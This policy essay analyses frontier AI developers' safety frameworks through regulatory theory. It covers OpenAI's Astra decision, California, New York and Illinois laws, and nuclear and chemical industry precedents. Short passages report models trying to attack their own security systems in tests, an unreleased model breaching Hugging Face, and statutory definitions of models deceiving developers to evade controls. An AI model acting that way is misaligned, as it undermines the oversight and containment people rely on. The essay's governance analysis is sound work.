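# Self-regulation, meta-regulation and enforced self-regulation applied to frontier AI

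## Developer safety frameworks and the parts of a regulatory regime

In self-regulation, a firm or an industry writes, monitors or enforces the rules for its own conduct. Scholars of regulation have studied it for decades, mostly in older industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, mining and finance, and have described several ways a state can build on it. Under meta-regulation, an outside body oversees how firms regulate themselves instead of telling them directly what to do. Enforced self-regulation, a model from the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, relies more on the law. Each firm must write its own rules, a regulator approves them or sends them back, and the state can punish a firm that breaks them.

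These ideas now apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models or models close to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of the rules that govern the most severe risks from these models began as documents the companies wrote for themselves, including safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what point it will act, and which safeguards it will apply.

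### One framework, step by step

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because the company has since had to apply the framework's highest threshold to a real model. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it and trace a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must also be one that nobody could cause with older tools, and it must be either immediate or irremediable. Persuasion did not meet these conditions, so OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies.

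In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it committed to halting further development until it had specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

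OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance, for each test, a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds and give it the best supporting software they have, since a determined attacker would try to do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If doubt remains, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

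The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the group receives a second report that sets out each route by which the harm could occur, the safeguard on that route, and the evidence that the safeguard works. Some routes start with a malicious user and others with a misaligned model, one that takes harmful actions nobody asked for. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation and a committee of the board oversees the decision, but nobody outside the company has a vote. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the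 competitor.

The real case came in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the company's latest models. Astra was one reason for the pause. Another was that a different unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounted.

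By 1 September, OpenAI had judged Astra Critical, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had combined unknown flaws in a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer. It had also found a way from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also laid bait to see whether a model stuck on a hard task would attack the security systems around it. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient and released the model two days later (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026).

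So the framework burdened the company by delaying both training and release. It is harder to tell how far the written rule constrained the decision. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra already under suspicion, OpenAI was still promising a revision, and had spent the preceding weeks defining the stricter security requirements while smaller training runs continued. Its 1 September announcement gives the 91.5% figure but not the figure that would have counted as a failure.

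### What the published frameworks have in common

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has compared developers' safety frameworks element by element. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the most recent count, covers the twelve published by December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
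| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to draw out the model's full capability | 7 |

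All twelve frameworks share the elements that are easiest for a developer to promise. Commitments to stop are rarer, and some are partial. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic and NVIDIA do the reverse. METR's count also records whether an element is present but gives little indication of how strong it is. Cohere's framework counts towards several of the totals, though it covers risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are far less severe than mass casualties.

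The table reflects the frameworks as they stood at the end of 2025, and some have changed since. Google DeepMind issued a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Anthropic entirely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July. The rewrite commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these reports must include the company's reasons for going ahead with development and deployment.

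### Four jobs that someone has to do

Any regulatory regime involves four jobs: writing the rule, checking conduct against it, judging whether a breach has occurred, and punishing the breach. Someone other than the state can do each of these jobs, as restaurant kitchen hygiene shows.

| Job | The firm | The industry | A third party | The state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The owner forbids storing raw chicken above cooked food | A trade association issues a hygiene code | A certification company sets the standard for its label | A food agency issues a regulation |
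| Checking conduct | The head chef looks in the fridge every night | The association sends a visitor | The certifier sends an auditor | A health inspector turns up unannounced |
| Judging a breach | The owner decides whether the cook broke the rule | A panel of fellow restaurateurs hears the case | The certifier's review board decides | A court decides |
| Punishing it | The owner suspends the cook | The association expels the restaurant | The certifier withdraws the label | The authorities fine the restaurant or close it |

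A regime can use a different column for each row. For example, the owner might write the hygiene plan, a paid auditor might check it, and a court might impose the fine. Asking only whether an industry "regulates itself" therefore rarely gets a useful answer.

Anthropic's early experience is close to a pure case of one firm performing every regulatory function. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, still posted on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and the new version of the policy lengthened the interval between tests to six months. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the delay, which outsiders would hardly have learned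 about otherwise, but the same company wrote the rule, found the breach, judged it harmless and then loosened the rule.

Other parties have begun to take over some of the rule-writing and checking from developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight, perhaps by the end of 2026, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That would move some of the rule-writing from individual firms to the industry. Checking has moved a little towards third parties. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

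### Means, results and management

Whoever writes a rule also has to choose what it specifies. A rule on means prescribes the measure, such as keeping a restaurant's fridge at or below five degrees. A rule on results sets the outcome and leaves the measure open, for example by capping the bacteria in the food served. A rule on the management process requires the restaurant to work out where its food could become dangerous, decide what to do at each of those points, and keep records. This last kind is called management-based regulation, and it requires the firm to plan for a risk and manage it but lets the firm choose the measures.

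A rule on means might require a frontier developer to keep model weights on an isolated network. A rule on results might forbid releasing any model that enables a novice to make a known biological weapon. Existing laws mostly prescribe a process. The passage of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that METR reproduces requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, but the passage does not set those thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly has signatories define their own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

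The right kind of rule depends largely on what the regulator knows. A regulator that prescribes specific measures must know which ones work. If it prescribes results instead, it must be able to observe them, which it can't do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Rules on how companies manage risk require less knowledge from the people who write them, but someone must still be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

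A firm nearly always knows more about its own operations than its regulator does, and in frontier AI the gap is wide. Astra, for example, existed only inside OpenAI. The public learned that the model might be Critical the day after the company found this, because OpenAI chose to publish it. To repeat the tests, a regulator would have needed a copy of the model without its usual refusals, a secure place to run it, and people able to recognise a new browser exploit. OpenAI also earns its money by releasing models, so the party that knows most about the risks has a financial interest in how they are assessed.

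Governments do get some access. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. But such access depends on the developers' consent, and a presidential order of June 2026 kept the federal arrangement for early access voluntary.

Even a regulator with full access to a firm's files would face uncertainty, because the firm itself does not fully know what its models can do. OpenAI acknowledges this by treating its own test results as a lower bound. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

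### From voluntary documents to legal duties

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first in September of that year, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind's dates from 17 May 2024, according to the version list in *The Frontier Safety Framework*. That month, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to adopt frameworks, and four more joined later. The promise was voluntary, and companies kept it unevenly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) had only three detailed frameworks to compare that August. After the number had grown to twelve, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

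California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that involve safety frameworks (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the EU built its Code around them. CSIS compared nine texts, including state bills, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, and found the same core elements in all of them: writing a framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. It also found that the more demanding American bills had failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. This may be a sign that the companies' practices were sensible, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that bills pass more easily when they require what firms have already agreed to do.

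Voluntary pledges have continued alongside the laws. By early October 2026, six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a joint commitment at the White House to outside audits and board oversight, according to 유 (2026) in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*.

The laws have also begun to change what developers write. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices line up with California's law and the EU Code. Its risk tiers include harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the 2025 Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes the older document as the foundation of its approach and applied it, rather than the new one, to Astra that summer.

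## Types of self-regulation and where developer frameworks fall

People loosely call both of OpenAI's frameworks self-regulation, but the company wrote the second with legal duties in mind, while no law required the first. Scholars have classified such cases in several ways, and they do not all put developers' frameworks in the same category.

### Three ways of sorting

In *Constitutionalising Self-Regulation* (1996), the legal scholar Julia Black distinguishes four types of self-regulation by what the state does. Suppose an association of restaurants writes a hygiene code and disciplines members who ignore it. The self-regulation is mandated if the government told the association to do this within broad limits set by the government, and sanctioned if the association drafts the code and the government must approve it. It is coerced if the association acts because ministers have threatened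 to legislate if it doesn't, and voluntary if the state has taken no active part, even indirectly.

The British press is a well-known case of coerced self-regulation. In 1990 a government committee under David Calcutt proposed giving newspapers eighteen months to show that they could regulate themselves, and imposing a statutory system if they failed. The newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission within a year.

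Black uses "self" to mean a group, such as an industry or a profession, that governs its own members. Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, instead distinguish between a single firm that regulates itself and an industry whose association sets and enforces rules for all its members, though they write mostly about industries. They also distinguish cases by how much of the work the state hands over. A private body may write and enforce the rules under state oversight, or the state may keep one of these jobs, for example by enforcing rules that private parties wrote.

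In *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and Evan Mendelson (2010) divide any regulation into a regulator, a target, a command and a consequence. Under self-regulation, the target issues commands to itself and imposes the consequences, either alone or through an association. Meta-regulation differs in that an outside regulator deliberately induces the target to do this.

A framework that one developer writes for itself therefore counts as self-regulation for Coglianese and Mendelson and as the individual kind for Gunningham and Rees, but falls outside Black's definition. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would meet all three definitions. Black also treats coerced self-regulation as a type of self-regulation, whereas a deliberate threat from a minister looks like meta-regulation under Coglianese and Mendelson's definition. The label affects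 where one looks for weaknesses. Someone who classed press regulation as self-regulation would examine whether newspapers were willing to discipline one another, while someone who classed it as meta-regulation would examine whether newspapers still believed the threat.

### Six regimes side by side

Black's sanctioned type differs from the others in requiring approval, so it helps to distinguish drafting a rule from having the power to send the draft back.

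| Regime | Who writes the framework | Who may reject the text | Who checks conduct | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary framework | The developer | Only its own leadership | The developer and any outsiders it invites | The developer |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | The developer, to an outline settled with governments | Nobody outside | The developer; outsiders can read what it publishes | Nobody, though its reputation may suffer |
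| California's SB 53 | The developer, on ten required subjects | Nobody, on grounds of weakness | The developer; a state office receives reports | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, on the same ten subjects | Nobody, on grounds of weakness | The developer; a new state office receives reports and can write rules | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
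| Illinois law | The developer, on the same ten subjects | Nobody, on grounds of weakness | An outside auditor whom the developer hires, every year from 2028 | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| EU regime | The developer, usually following a code that independent experts drafted | Nobody in advance; the European Commission can demand changes later | The developer and the Commission's AI Office | The Commission, through fines |

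No regime in the table lets an outsider block a weak framework before it applies, so none is sanctioned self-regulation or Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, both of which require that power. The three state laws are closest to Black's mandated type, except that they bind individual firms and leave enforcement to the state. Gunningham and Rees's description, private rule-writing with public enforcement, fits them better.

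### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties, including the framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could therefore train a frontier model without having to produce a framework.

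The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's own threshold for "severe harm" is far higher. The law covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

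A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

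Information then flows in three directions:

- To the public, when a large developer releases a new model: summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- To California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence: a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
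- To the same office, within 15 days of discovery: any "critical safety incident". If one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of model weights and loss of control if either causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a breach like the one at Hugging Face hurt nobody and cost less than a billion dollars, the developer would have to report it to California only if the deception clause applied.

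A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can bring the case. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, or fails to follow its own framework. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no penalty under it if they don't.

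No official approves the framework. The Attorney General could presumably sue over a framework that omits a required subject, because the law penalises a failure to publish a "compliant document". But a developer that sets its thresholds far too high still meets the requirement to describe them.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is by design. They say SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers government to verify their claims. But the act provides much less for verification than for trust. It creates no inspectors and no right to repeat a developer's tests. Officials must rely on what developers send them, on employees whom the act protects from retaliation for reporting dangers, and on ordinary litigation. The report concludes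 that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it applies from 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten subjects as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the framework duties identical, which is nearly right. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording might give a court more grounds to fault a vague framework.

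Another difference is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, although the version lawmakers first passed had set $10 million and $30 million. A new developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services runs the scheme and must agree to any departure from quarterly reporting. The New York State Legislature's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) also lets the office write rules and require developers to send it their frameworks, but does not mention approving them.

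From 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence but is not one. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the statute requires no safety information in it. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day plus any fees owed, so a year without filing would cost a company $365,000 plus its share of the office's costs.

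Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law requires a similar disclosure statement and has New York's 72-hour deadline and the same penalties. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

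The main new requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. CSIS found that California lawmakers added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and that New York lawmakers removed theirs after fierce opposition. Under the Illinois act, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, and the state has a right to see only the redacted version.

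The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and say whether it has "substantially complied" with the section of the act that contains the framework duty. This would catch a developer that skipped its own tests, but not one whose framework requires too little. The audit also doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section. Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the law requires.

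### Voluntary, but under threat of law?

Black distinguishes voluntary from coerced self-regulation by why the industry acted, and the developers' reasons are unclear. When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in late 2023, the EU was rewriting its AI Act to cover generative models, and OpenAI was itself advocating licences for powerful models. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit that November. This request was not a threat, but it was active state involvement, so OpenAI's December framework does not quite meet Black's definition of voluntary self-regulation either.

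The Seoul commitments fit Black's four types even less well. They are generally called voluntary, but CSIS thinks companies and the summit's organisers probably negotiated the text for weeks. None of the four types covers a promise that governments request and help to word without threatening anyone.

The best candidate for coerced self-regulation is more recent. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the White House adviser Kevin Hassett said that the administration was considering an order allowing risky models to be released only after "they've been proven safe". Around the same time, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the federal testing centre evaluate their models before release. The order that followed in June was voluntary. This combination of threat, concession and retreat fits coerced self-regulation, but CSIS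 offers no evidence of the companies' motives, and the companies may have had other reasons to want good relations with the government.

Companies also influence legislation. Anthropic drafted a transparency framework as a recommendation to legislators, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. A law is hardly forced on a company that lobbies for it, though the company may be backing a mild law to avoid a harsher one. Calling a framework "voluntary" is therefore accurate about its legal status but reveals little about the company's motives.

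Developers' motives for writing the rules affect how long the rules will last. If they wrote them under threat, the rules should weaken once the threat fades. British press regulation is a discouraging precedent. In his 1993 review, Calcutt found the Press Complaints Commission ineffective and recommended a statutory tribunal, but the government declined to create one. For frontier AI, SB 53 now keeps part of the frameworks in place, but there is federal pressure against going further. In December 2025 the Trump administration set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants Congress to override those it considers burdensome.

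### Bound by a text one can rewrite

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", since whoever can bind can also release. The same objection can be made to SB 53, because a developer must obey a framework that it wrote and can amend whenever it likes.

Anthropic missed a deadline under its own framework in the first year. If that happened today, the Attorney General could sue the company for failing to comply with its framework, although the penalty for so small a lapse would presumably be small. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests, which the statute would allow if the company published the change and a justification.

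More worryingly, a developer could discover on Monday that a new model exceeds its threshold, raise the threshold on Tuesday and release the model on Wednesday. It would then have four weeks to publish the revised framework. It could not hide what it had done entirely, because the release report due on Wednesday must summarise the risk assessment and the developer may not mislead anyone about its compliance. The statute does not settle whether the published version binds the developer until a new one replaces it, though a court might hold that it does.

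Developer frameworks were regulation even before any statute existed, in the wide sense used in *Decentring Regulation* (Black, 2001), which includes rules that large organisations make without any government involvement. SB 53 also passes the narrower test of Coglianese and Mendelson, because it has a regulator, a target, a command and a consequence. The command is to publish a set of rules, keep to them and tell the truth about it. A developer can therefore no longer quietly ignore its own framework, but it still chooses the level of safety.

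It also gives developers a reason to make their frameworks less specific. The Attorney General can check whether a developer ran a particular test every three months as promised, but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to test "as appropriate". The Carnegie report lists the required level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

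## Conditions under which industry self-regulation works

The American laws leave the level of safety to developers, so a lot depends on whether they have their own reasons to set it high and hold one another to it. Scholars of older industries have proposed six conditions that make this more likely: few firms, a shared reputation, a credible threat of state action, conduct that others can see, sanctions on members, and private interests close to the public interest.

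### The reasoning behind the conditions

A firm that bears a share *s* of a collective loss *L* will pay the whole cost *C* of preventing it only if *sL* > *C*. For example, suppose one case of food poisoning would scare customers away from every stall in a food hall, at a total cost of $100,000, and hiring a hygiene inspector for $10,000 would prevent it. If the hall has five equal stalls, each stands to lose $20,000, so any one of them would gain by paying for the inspector by itself. If it has fifty, each stands to lose $2,000, so none would.

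The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups need sanctions, while a small group may manage without them because one or two members care enough to contribute more than their share. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, apply this argument to the chemical industry, where a company as large as DuPont might gain by improving the industry's reputation even if smaller firms contributed nothing.

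The arithmetic only works if customers blame the whole hall. If they can tell a clean stall from a dirty one, a poisoning may even send business to the neighbours. Joseph Rees named his book on nuclear power *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this shared fate. Jennifer Nash, who studied American trade associations, found that they had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. (A reputation that only a scheme's members enjoy is a different incentive, because it gives firms a reason to join.)

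A shared reputation also tempts firms to cheat, since each firm benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it behaves well. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three versions of this problem. Some firms free-ride on the efforts of others. Some of the worst polluters join a scheme to hide among cleaner firms (adverse selection). Others sign the code but don't do the work it requires (moral hazard). Members therefore need to be able to observe one another's conduct and punish violations.

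Trade associations are often poor at punishing members, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties competitors may impose on each other. The state can make up for this weakness if firms believe it will step in when they fail. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called the nuclear regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

King and Lenox also explain why whether self-regulation works depends on how closely the industry's interest matches the public's. Overfishing hurts the fishermen who do it, so a fishermen's union has to protect the fish. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation, which an industry association can protect with public relations while the pollution continues.

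Scholars disagree most about sanctions. Many economists hold that self-regulation fails without explicit penalties. Others think that embarrassment in front of peers, shared norms and the exchange of good practice can have much of the same effect. The nuclear and chemical industries make a useful comparison because both set up ambitious schemes after a disaster, but only the nuclear scheme had strong enforcement behind it.

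### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted. By December the nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees, drawing on well over one hundred interviews, credits INPO with much of the dramatic improvement in safety that followed. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the US commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked some thirty years after its founding.

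INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical twenty-person team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. INPO had a budget of $99 million and paid industry salaries, so it avoided the shortage of expertise common in government inspectorates.

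Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had scored a 4 had to explain why at the meeting. A 5 triggered a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. The utilities' mutual insurer also charged plants with better grades less. No utility ever left INPO, and one that did would probably have lost its insurance.

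INPO kept the grades from the public but told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, its inspectors began reporting pervasive problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy the inspectors, and their concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Even in this case, which established INPO's reputation, peer pressure took more than three years and needed a government order to work.

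We know more about how INPO works than about how much it improved safety. The oil spill commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in what it calls collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. But every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the government was also changing its rules. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture, if it ever had a robust one, to anti-nuclear protesters, and points to the extra regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) argues that the NRC was itself lax and left significant safety problems unresolved for nearly twenty years. If POGO is right, either INPO achieved more on its own than the "gorilla" account implies, or safety improved less than the industry believed.

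Electricity companies were worse at regulating themselves without the backing of a regulator. After political opposition blocked rules on toxic coal ash, the Environmental Protection Agency left the industry to follow its own voluntary plan. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. This is only one case, but storing ash is much simpler than running a reactor.

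### The chemical industry without an iron fist

The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main trade association required every member to adopt the programme, which had six codes and over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but each company chose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

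King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database to which plants must report their toxic emissions. Between 130 and 160 of these firms were in the programme at any one time, but they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

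Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, as Olson's argument suggests. So were firms that polluted more than others of their size and type, which fits adverse selection. After 1990, members improved their scores by 0.045 a year less than non-members did, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. This difference was statistically significant, but it was not when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own earlier record, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed their improvement.

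Responsible Care may still have done some good. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about eleven percentage points after 1990, and members' by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the public's attention to the firms outside it, in which case comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The oil spill commission judges the programme more favourably and credits its success to pressure from the executives of leading firms, but King and Lenox's emissions data show little success.

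Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care. In 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later listed what effective programmes share, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: pressure from governments or campaigners, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules.

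### Which firms keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied individual firms instead of an association. Using a sample of US industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, they examined which of those that had promised to regulate themselves did so. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

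*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, by the same two scholars, found that facilities which committed to self-policing later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but again only if they had clean records. Regulators also inspected the self-policing facilities less, which is a problem if close scrutiny helps make firms keep such commitments.

Facilities chose whether to commit, so some of these differences may reflect the kind of firm that makes a promise. Still, the results suggest that a threat from the state may not always help. A firm facing a specific threat may promise whatever makes the threat go away, whereas routine inspection continues after the promise and applies to competitors too.

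### How frontier developers compare

Self-regulation works better in an industry with few firms, a condition that frontier AI at first appears to meet. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, by the Harvard law student Mark Thomas (2026), expects a self-regulatory body for frontier AI to have perhaps a dozen members, fewer than half as many as INPO. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says that a group this small is relatively easy to keep track of legally.

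But the number of developers is small only at the frontier. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and, as Ball notes, often remove its safeguards with very little computing power. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveys work concluding that controls run through a few large cloud providers would leave such models ungoverned. Several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and an association of American companies could neither inspect nor punish them. As long as open-weight models trail the frontier, the leading firms can still decide how the newest dangerous capabilities are first released, but they can't contain them afterwards.

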